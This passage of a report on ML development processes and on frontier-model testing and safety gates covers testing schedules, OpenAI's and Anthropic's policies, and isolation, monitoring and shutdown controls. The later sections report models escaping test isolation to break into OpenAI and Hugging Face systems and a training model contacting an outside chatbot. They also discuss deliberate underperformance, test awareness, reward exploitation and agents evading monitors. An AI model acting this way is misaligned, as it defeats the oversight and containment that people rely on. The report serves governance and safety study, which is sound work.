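AMLAS and the W-shaped process both require someone to know what system the model will be part of. The developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know this, because customers may put the same model into a homework helper or a hospital system. AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before release. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that its stages on requirements and data may also help with reinforcement learning, but they don't claim that the whole method transfers. Some frontier developers have borrowed the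 idea of a safety case without following the six AMLAS stages.

### Agreeing on what to test

A model can pass all its tests and still be unusable because nobody told its developers what the product needed. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of data scientists who deliver an accurate model that responds too slowly. To address this problem, the paper proposes Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt"), which comes from the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University.

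In MLTE, the developers and the people who will use the model first negotiate a measure of accuracy and a minimum score. The developers then revise the model until it exceeds that score. Next, a wider group negotiates what else the model must do in the system, such as staying within a limit on running costs or handling damaged inputs to a given standard. Developers use a software library to define each required quality as a "property", with a measurement and a range of acceptable results. The library stores the results and produces a report comparing them with the agreed properties.

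This makes it harder to change a requirement quietly after seeing the results, but it doesn't determine which requirements to set. The prototype grouped its properties under functionality, robustness and costs, so a team worried about dangerous advice would have to raise it during the negotiation and write its own measurement.

Evaluation-driven development involves less formal agreement and faster cycles. Its supporters apply it to products built on language models, where a team may write a demonstration in an afternoon and then struggle to make it reliable. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a cycle of building, deploying to a few people, monitoring, evaluating and revising. Its example is an education company whose assistant answers questions about courses:

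- The company started with about 50 questions, most of them written by a language model playing the part of students. Experts marked the answers as helpful or unhelpful and explained why.
- It then generated 100 more exchanges, and the answers that experts accepted became the test set.
- Automatic checks compared new answers with the accepted ones and looked for wrong source documents, high costs, slow responses and signs of invention.

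The team uses the reason for a rejection to decide what to work on next. If the assistant retrieved the wrong document, engineers work on the search function. If it made something up, they may change the instructions to keep it closer to its sources. The company is a composite of several clients, and the people who describe the method also sell a course on it, so the example is more useful as an explanation of the process than as evidence for it. The team also adjusted its pass marks after looking at results. That is sensible when developing a measure of helpfulness, but a safety gate would mean little if a team could lower the pass mark after a failure.

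Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, begins instead with six kinds of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, leaks of private data, bias, instability after updates, and deliberate misuse. Each risk has its own tests. For harmful advice, a team keeps a set of requests that the product must refuse or redirect, and for instability, it repeats earlier tests to see whether behaviour has changed. Zhou divides the product into a layer of safeguards, a layer that manages the language model, and the surrounding application, so that testers can check each part for faults. The framework grew out of work on an assistant for clinical research software. Zhou argues that methods such as AMLAS provide useful ideas but do not yet address the ways conversational systems fail.

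### Interviews about the V-model

A trained model has no detailed design to review, but the V-model may still help organise the people who build a product around it. For *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Wu (2024) interviewed 11 practitioners from nine companies, whom he found through his own contacts and theirs. Four had worked as machine learning scientists, and the others were mainly software developers. The interviews lasted one to two hours and covered problems reported in earlier studies and whether the V-model would help.

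Many of the problems concerned communication and responsibility. One team had planned to run its model whenever a user clicked "save". The results were so good that the team decided to run it after every new word instead, and on launch day several engineers had to deal with the surge in requests. The participant agreed that a review of the requirements could have prevented this. Other practitioners described faults they could not trace to either the model or the rest of the product. One said it was unclear whether scientists or software engineers should test the whole system.

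Wu drew eight propositions from the interviews. In them, he recommends written requirements and designs for both the whole system and the model, separate requirements and tests for the data, a named owner for the tests at every level, and documents that every profession involved can understand. He concluded that the V-model fits many of the collaboration problems but takes extra effort.

Participants gave opinions about the V-model, but nobody used it in the study. They considered it as a possible answer to problems Wu had raised, which makes agreement easy. Most companies had only one representative, and no safety specialists took part. The findings are reasonable evidence that teams lack clear responsibilities and up-to-date requirements, but they don't show that a V-model would catch more harmful behaviour. Some participants doubted that anyone could estimate a model's effects accurately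 at the design stage. Wu also acknowledges that every change during a project would mean updating all the related documents, which is awkward when the work is largely experiments.

### One failed test in a V and in a spiral

Suppose a company builds an assistant to answer medical questions. It rents a language model from a developer and adds a classifier that checks each message for signs of a crisis. Before release, testers simulate 200 conversations with users at risk of self-harm. In nine of them, the assistant states a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. In most of these, the user mentioned feeling desperate early on and asked about the dose much later, in a neutral tone.

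In a V-shaped process, the failed test leads the team across to the specification that it checks, and then down the left arm until they find the fault:

- If the classifier missed an obvious cry for help, the fault is in one component. The team improves the classifier and repeats its unit tests.
- If the classifier can recognise despair but only ever sees the latest message, the fault is in the architecture. The team gives it the whole conversation and repeats the integration tests.
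- If the requirements only mention single messages, the team rewrites them, reviews every design that depends on them, and writes new tests.

In every case, the team repeats the tests up the right arm of the V, ending with the full self-harm test. This leaves a clear record of the failure, the fix and the repeated tests. The V is less useful if the classifier and the architecture work as specified and the fault is in the language model. No design document explains why the model gave the dose, and the company may not be able to retrain a model that it rents.

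In a spiral process, the team treats the nine failures as the largest known risk and plans the next cycle around them. It lists its alternatives. It could show the classifier the whole conversation, pay the developer to fine-tune the model, pass risky conversations to a nurse, or stop answering questions about doses. It might spend two weeks building rough versions of the cheapest options and counting, for each, how often the assistant still gives a dangerous dose and how often it turns away a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets. At the review, managers choose an option, fund another cycle, or cancel the product.

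The spiral makes it easier to question the product itself. In a V, the team can only do that by reopening the requirements at the top, which is expensive and unpopular late in a project. However, the spiral leaves more to judgement. Managers under pressure may decide that a late launch is a bigger risk than nine bad conversations in 200, and the spiral has no rule for which earlier tests to repeat. If the company has the model fine-tuned, it should test for much more than self-harm, since fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The company could use a spiral cycle to find the fix and still require the new version to pass every test on the right arm of the V before release.

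### How the proposals compare, and which ones teams have used

| Proposal | What it takes as fixed | What sends the team back | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's nine stages | The evaluation metrics, which engineers choose before testing | Poor evaluation results, errors in use, or a change in the data | Narrow components of commercial products |
| CRISP-ML(Q) | The success criteria, once the first phase is over | Poor data, missed criteria, or declining performance after release | Narrow components that are not safety-critical |
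| AMLAS | The system's safety requirements and its operating environment | A safety requirement that the model does not meet | A narrow component that learns from labelled examples |
| EASA's W-shaped process | The component's requirements and operating conditions | A failed check of the trained model or of the converted one | A narrow component of an aviation system |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Very little; the organisation decides | The organisation's own criteria, including continuous validation | Either kind of model, at the cost of detail |
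| MLTE | The requirements agreed in each negotiation | A result below the agreed minimum | A model for a known system and known users |
| Evaluation-driven development | The intended users and situations, and often the underlying language model | Answers that reviewers or automatic checks reject | A product with a set purpose, built on a general-purpose model |
| V-model, as Wu adapts it | The boundaries between parts, and who is responsible for each | A failed test, or a mismatch between requirements and design | A whole product that contains a trained model |

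Every proposal except ISO/IEC 5338 requires a team to know roughly what the model is for. This requirement is the main obstacle to using those proposals for a general-purpose model. A developer can still apply them to one use at a time, or adopt individual rules, such as independent verification or a new evaluation before every update.

Microsoft's workflow has the best evidence of use. Amershi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at the company and sent a survey to 4,195, of whom 551 replied. Lorenzoni, Nascimento and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Model Development from a Software Engineering Perspective*, reviewed research up to June 2020 and judged Microsoft's workflow the most comprehensive and accepted. The evidence that following it well leads to better products is weaker. Respondents to the Microsoft survey who rated their team's process as more mature also rated it as more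 effective, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.76 depending on the activity, but each respondent gave both ratings.

CRISP-DM is still in use a quarter of a century after its publication. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (2026) followed it to study casting defects in a foundry. The study's last phase outlines how staff could use the results in production, but it does not include the monitoring phase that CRISP-ML(Q) adds. Studer and colleagues based CRISP-ML(Q)'s additions on industrial practice and the research literature, but they presented the whole process as a proposal and invited companies to try it.

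Researchers have tried AMLAS on at least one complete component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses it to present a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. The method calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence, even for a single narrow function like this. MLTE had working software in 2023, but Maffey and colleagues had not yet evaluated it with practitioners. Wu knew of no organisation that had adopted the V-model for machine learning.

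In practice, teams may follow a simpler process than any of these proposals. Lorenzoni and colleagues describe a survey which found that six Brazilian software companies developed models in four stages (understanding the problem, handling the data, building the model and monitoring it), with no separate stage for evaluation.

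## At which points in development are frontier models tested?

The earliest published schedules for testing frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, were based on computing power. In a 2023 draft of its safety framework, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, planned to test at every doubling of effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a training run uses three times as much computing as the last one and its algorithms are three times as efficient, effective compute has risen ninefold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set a longer interval of a fourfold rise in effective compute or three months of improvements made after pretraining, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Over a hundredfold rise, OpenAI's rule would have required six tests, and Anthropic's would have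 required three on compute alone.

Anthropic meant to combine this interval with a safety margin. A model that passed was supposed to be far enough below a capability threshold to stay below it after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Since the next test was due after a fourfold increase, this would leave a buffer of a factor of 1.5. But evaluators can only establish such a margin if they can predict how dangerous capabilities grow with compute. In the policy's online history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence.

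The three-month limit between tests also caused problems. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its staff were still improving their elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. It concluded that the limit made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and in October 2024 it extended the limit to six months.

Training compute is a good trigger for testing only if ability comes mainly from larger training runs. Reinforcement learning can teach a pretrained model to write and debug software without coming close to doubling its total training compute. Giving the model a web browser and a command line then lets it do far more without any additional training compute. Developers therefore need to test after changes that don't trigger a compute rule. Compute is still useful for deciding which models can skip the deeper assessments. Some developers exempt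 models below a certain amount of training compute, unless the models are specialised, for example because they were trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Quick tests and expert studies

No developer can run its most thorough tests on every checkpoint, so cheap tests help to decide when expensive ones are due. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how this works, drawing mainly on the practices of the Forum's members, who are frontier developers. It distinguishes three types of assessment:

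- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough, mostly on automated benchmarks. It takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has a skill that would remove an obstacle to severe harm. It combines automated and manual tests with expert review. For a model near a threshold, it takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.
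- A threat simulation acts out a large part of an attack. For biological weapons, novices might attempt a safe substitute for the necessary steps, some with the model's help and some without. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource intensive.

Suppose a developer's last model scored 60% on a set of biology questions, and experts judged it safe to release. A new model that scores 58% on these and similar tests probably needs no further study. If the new model scores 75%, the developer asks biologists to investigate. They may believe most amateurs fail because they lack laboratory skills, so they test whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory work. If it can, and no other obstacle remains, the developer has reason to pay for a threat simulation. In practice, developers may run different types of assessment at the same time or return to an earlier one.

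OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a similar approach. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a new level of risk. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove it, so OpenAI also considers attacks by human experts, expert advice and costly studies by outside organisations. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

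This approach works best if the cheap tests raise too many alarms rather than too few. A false alarm wastes some of the experts' time, but if a test misses a danger, the experts may never look for it. The Forum warns that two models may do equally well on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow, dangerous area. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may miss harm that emerges over a conversation. Anthropic recommended having a second model play the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This test is still automated, so developers can repeat it often.

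Cheap tests also become less useful as models improve, because once models score near the maximum, a test can no longer show that one of them is below a threshold. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such a case in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Scores were near the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company judged the model's capabilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic wrote that month that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already said it would write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached that threshold.

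A threat simulation may cost too much to repeat for every model. The Forum suggests that developers could run them periodically to estimate the risk from AI models in general, then apply the results to representative models. Developers may therefore get their most realistic evidence about a new model from a study of an older one.

### Before training

Before training starts, there is no model to test, so developers have to forecast. According to the Frontier Model Forum, research and assessment teams often work together to identify planned runs that might produce a large jump in ability. They consider the expected compute, any major improvements in algorithms, the kinds of input the model will handle, and whether the company plans to launch it in its most capable product series. Teams usually skip the deeper assessments for models they expect to remain well below the frontier. For a model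 that may go well beyond the frontier, the assessment team may analyse possible threats in advance, then recommend closer monitoring during training, stronger safeguards or changes to the training data.

These forecasts are unreliable. The Forum calls the science of predicting capabilities nascent and says it is hard to extrapolate a model's final abilities even from early checkpoints. A forecast can help a team reserve experts and computing time, but it is weak evidence that a model will be safe.

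A developer can also delay training until its own safeguards are ready. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, this moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The company was also assessing major algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training, and checking how easily it could monitor the resulting models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes the announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause would apply later in development and would not by itself stop the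 company from training a model or using it internally.

### During training

Once training is under way, evaluators can test checkpoints. Developers that train many models may do this continuously, using what the Forum calls leading indicators. These include perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and scores on benchmarks that the model is unlikely to max out. A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models prompts a closer look. Some developers have begun to build real-time dashboards of these indicators, but in April 2025 the Forum said this was not yet established practice.

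The tests at this stage are mostly shallow, partly because a model that does not yet follow instructions reliably may fail questions it could otherwise answer. Evaluators can get more information by awarding partial credit or splitting a hard task into the skills it requires. For example, a model that cannot yet complete a cyberattack may complete three of its five steps at one checkpoint and four at the next.

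If deeper tests confirm a dangerous jump, the developer may tighten security for the rest of the training run, restrict access to the model, or add technical safeguards before any staff use it. An unexpectedly low score can also justify further testing, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

For some dangers, a test just before release comes too late. Thieves may steal the weights during training, and a model that can act on its own or deceive its evaluators may pose a risk before anyone outside the company has used it. Evaluators can leave many tests of whether a model would help a novice make a weapon until near the launch, because the novice usually needs access to a released model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sets different rules for two levels of dangerous capability.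 A model at the lower level, "High", needs sufficient safeguards against misuse before deployment and suitable security during development, while one at the upper level, "Critical", needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI can only apply the rule for "Critical" models in time if it tests unfinished models.

### Before internal deployment

Testing before internal deployment starts when a company decides to give a new model real work. The version tested should be the one staff will use, with the same tools and permissions. Evaluators need to know how the model behaves when it can change code or run experiments, and whether the company would notice if it misbehaved. One way to check whether the company would notice is to test its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. OpenAI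 reported doing this in October 2026, according to Business Standard.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the company's review before internal deployment. However, the timing rule in Anthropic's policy is about publication. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. The rule covers the risk that a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems commits sabotage and the risk that AI automates research.

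The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, not when it first uses the model, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Anthropic could therefore use a model extensively inside the company before the public learns of its risks. The rule usefully compares each model with those Anthropic has analysed publicly instead of with the previous internal version, so if the company makes ten small improvements without publishing an analysis, their combined effect can still trigger one.

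OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use more narrowly. It applies to externally deployed models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the danger is that a model will circumvent oversight. The Forum suggests that after a large jump in ability, developers may give only essential teams access to a model until safeguards and monitoring are in place.

### Before release

Most of the deeper testing takes place shortly before release, prompted by the planned launch. Evaluators test a release candidate, which is close to the version users will receive. A model that is only a small advance may need just a few days of automated comparison, but one near a capability threshold needs a bottleneck assessment and possibly a threat simulation. The Forum advises leaving spare time in the schedule for unexpected findings. Its time estimates for each assessment are based on methods from April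 2025, and greater automation may have shortened the work since.

A developer can start a limited release before it finishes testing, which the Forum describes as an option when early results indicate minimal risk. The developer might give the model to trusted partners or to people paid to attack it, or allow each user only a small number of requests. Some developers instead add safeguards strong enough for the worst result they think possible, and continue detailed assessments during a limited deployment. This makes sense if harm would build up gradually and the developer could withdraw the model in time. It offers little protection against sudden, severe harm, and none if the developer has published the weights.

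### After release and Anthropic's reporting cycle

Testing continues after release because people find new uses for a model and new ways to improve its performance. For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It also argues that testing before release is unsuited to assessing some dangers, such as influence campaigns. These depend on what many accounts do over time, so OpenAI expects to learn more about them from monitoring real use than from questioning the model before release.

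Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required its main review, the Risk Report, every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic must present its evaluations, describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also reassess whether any decisions made between reports to deploy such higher-risk models internally still seem reasonable.

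These reports are separate from system cards, which come out with new models. If Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis without waiting for the next report. The system card can serve as this analysis.

Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, about six months after the first, and chose a coverage date of 15 July, the full 30 days allowed before publication. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic had no plans to ship. The filters in the article's title were classifiers meant to stop anyone from getting help with a biological weapon,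 and they were off for the contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Testing a release candidate would not normally reveal such a gap, because the classifiers could work in the test and still be missing from one group's access. Reviewing how the company runs its models can reveal it, although this gap had lasted for eleven months.

External review takes even longer. METR published its review of the report's section on misalignment on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date, so a policymaker who waited for it would have been reading about Anthropic's models as they were in mid-July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report.

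Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets target dates for improving its safeguards. It gives no schedule for testing models, and the company describes the goals as public aims rather than hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method of attacking its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that would find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for successful attacks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of a target of 1 January 2027, with an automated system that it had compared with bounties run between 20 April and 11 September. If the system continues to work as well as this comparison suggests, Anthropic could repeat a test that used to take months of outside effort whenever it changes a classifier.

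### The schedules in late 2026

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and OpenAI's governance framework with the Forum's advice, which binds nobody.

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | No date or compute trigger for tests | Assessment may take place during development | Forecasts before a run, then quick tests during it; deeper tests after an unusual jump |
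| Internal deployment | Published analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks | Covered in some cases, with no interval | Limited access after a large jump, until safeguards are ready |
| Release | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Automated tests before deployment, with expert and outside evidence also considered | Tests before release, or alongside a limited release if early results show minimal risk |
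| After release | Every publicly deployed model covered in the next Risk Report | Monitoring, and further assessment where needed | Lessons from models in use inform later assessments |
| Fixed frequency | Risk Reports every 3–6 months; none for individual tests | None in the rules on risk assessment | None |

Of the three, only Anthropic sets a fixed interval, and it applies to reports rather than to tests. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, but the policy doesn't specify which tests to use or how recent the results must be. Under the early compute rules, an outsider who knew the size of a training run could have worked out when a test was due. The current triggers depend on whether a model is "significantly" more capable or more dangerous, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself. That judgement is probably a better guide to danger than the amount of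 compute, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve published frontier safety frameworks, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's, specified when or how often to evaluate models. The exceptions were those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. The usual times were during training, before deployment and after deployment. Some of the thresholds METR quotes also affect when tests are useful. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical level of risk and the company cannot reduce that risk, so it needs results before development ends. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misuse, misalignment and machine learning research, and a model could cross either of the last two while only the company's own staff were using it.

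The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, requires companies that sign it to divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. Evaluators therefore have a further tier to keep testing for. OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as its public summary under the code, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. If a model reached the third tier in any of these, OpenAI would have to define a fourth.

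## What must be shown at each gate, and who decides?

A testing schedule sets when a developer collects evidence, but not how good the evidence must be or who can stop the work if it falls short. OpenAI addresses these questions in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak. OpenAI also has to decide during the research stage whether a training run should continue, so a model can face three gates: continued training, internal deployment and release.

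OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach. Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers, stop dangerous requests and actions. Monitoring lets staff notice odd behaviour and step in. During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet be sure how well aligned the model is. Using the model for real work means taking it out of isolation, so OpenAI needs better evidence about the model's own behaviour before it allows staff to do so.

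### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets capability thresholds for severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, out of reach with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories met these conditions in April 2025, and each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route that has no ready precedent.

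| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
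| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research; one sign would be a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Models at High generally need safeguards before release, and models at Critical need them during development. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before its staff use the model on a large scale. For High self-improvement, the specific guidelines list only tighter security. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough for a Critical model.

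Decision-makers at OpenAI receive two reports. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews both and estimates the remaining risk. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the SAG may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

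Suppose a new model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. The Capabilities Report places it at High. The Safeguards Report shows that the classifiers stop nearly every direct request for help with an attack, but often miss a request that the user spreads over ten conversations. The SAG might recommend better monitoring of accounts before release. The leadership, which is also responsible for the company's revenue, makes the final decision. It could accept the recommendation, or release the model anyway and answer to the board committee.

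Developers also have some freedom to change the requirements. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It has promised to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These promises limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, but OpenAI decides whether it has kept them.

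The Capabilities Report depends on accurate test results, but a model may deliberately underperform. If it does, OpenAI plans either to find a way to draw out the model's full ability or to assume a cautious upper limit on that ability. Assuming an upper limit is safer at a gate, although it could hold back a harmless model.

In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. OpenAI was still using its High and Critical thresholds in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has separate sections on the evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities.

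### Why the first gate moved into training

OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards against severe harm during development only for models that reached Critical. This rule was not designed for what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got past the controls and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a release gate would never have examined it.

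Testing a dangerous ability can be riskier than ordinary use, because evaluators push the model to do its best. If the barrier around the test is weaker than they think, a model that performs well can end up carrying out a real attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleges this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

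OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August, gives a second reason for caution. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run.

In another failure on 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, then added blocks in two independent layers.

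The concern extends beyond OpenAI. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, argues that rapid progress has outpaced several practices used to manage risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. The institute wants to help the industry agree on better practices and is not trying to impose requirements.

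### Continuing to train

Before it can continue a training run, OpenAI needs evidence that the model will stay inside its environment. It now trains frontier models behind three barriers. One limits what each job can access, another separates the job from the computer it runs on, and the third cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

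It also needs a reliable way to stop the model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes OpenAI's central system, Control Room. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before the model can answer. When somebody stops a job, Control Room refuses permission, and the model stops answering within 35 seconds. Researchers do not have to build an off switch into their own programs. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop as well.

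Cooper's gatekeepers can enforce a refusal because they control the budget for the next stage. Control Room gives OpenAI similar control over computing, which makes the gate much harder to ignore than a written rule. But the 35 seconds are counted from when somebody orders a stop. In September, most of the delay probably came before that, while people worked out what was happening. A monitoring model can now order a stop itself, but this saves that time only if the model detects the problem.

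Evidence about alignment comes from the training run as it proceeds. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often the company's monitors flag misaligned behaviour at successive steps of reinforcement learning. A sudden rise may mean that the training rewards something it should not. Staff use this evidence to decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run.

On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* contains early guidelines for these documents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. The main recommendations are:

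- **Training tasks.** AI agents and human reviewers should clean up the training data, and the scoring should penalise models that exploit flaws in a task.
- **Awareness of tests.** Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level that blocks further progress.
- **Visible reasoning.** Automatic graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, and monitors would learn less from it.
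- **Isolation.** Developers should use checkpoints from current training runs to attack the test environments and every service that the model might touch.
- **Records.** They should store transcripts of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert a person on call, and pause the run automatically before it causes harm.

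Several of these recommendations can serve as conditions at a gate. For example, a reviewer can check whether the transcripts are secure, or whether a model's awareness of tests exceeds the agreed level. But a document could satisfy all six recommendations without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Safety engineers expect more here. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safe autonomous systems and law at the University of York, want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they define a safety case as an argument that its makers can defend. By that definition, a list of controls is at most part of the evidence. The developer also has to state what level of risk it will accept, describe the conditions in which the claim holds, and explain why the evidence supports it.

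For a training run, such an argument might begin with the claim that the model is very unlikely to reach an outside system. The developer could support this with the results of attacks on each barrier. It would also need to show that a single mistake could not disable every barrier at once, since two barriers that share a faulty setting may protect little better than one. A critic could then challenge a specific step in the argument, which is much harder to do if the documentation only lists the barriers.

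OpenAI concedes much of this objection. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A safety case for training must also cover a model that keeps changing, so the documentation needs to state which new results would invalidate the case.

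The idea of applying safety cases to training is older than these guidelines. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI has since put a version of the idea into practice. According to The Insider, OpenAI requires an approved safety justification for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Because every such job needs one, most are probably much shorter than an aircraft manufacturer's safety case.

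Responsibility at this gate is spread across several levels. A monitor can stop an individual job automatically. 日本時事新聞 reports that the SAG may review decisions at any stage, with oversight from the board committee. Under the framework, if the issue is a capability threshold, leadership makes the final decision on the SAG's recommendation.

### Internal deployment

Before release, OpenAI moves a model out of its isolated research environment and lets staff use it for ordinary work, for example through an internal version of ChatGPT. The model may then have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, because a mistake by the model can now affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

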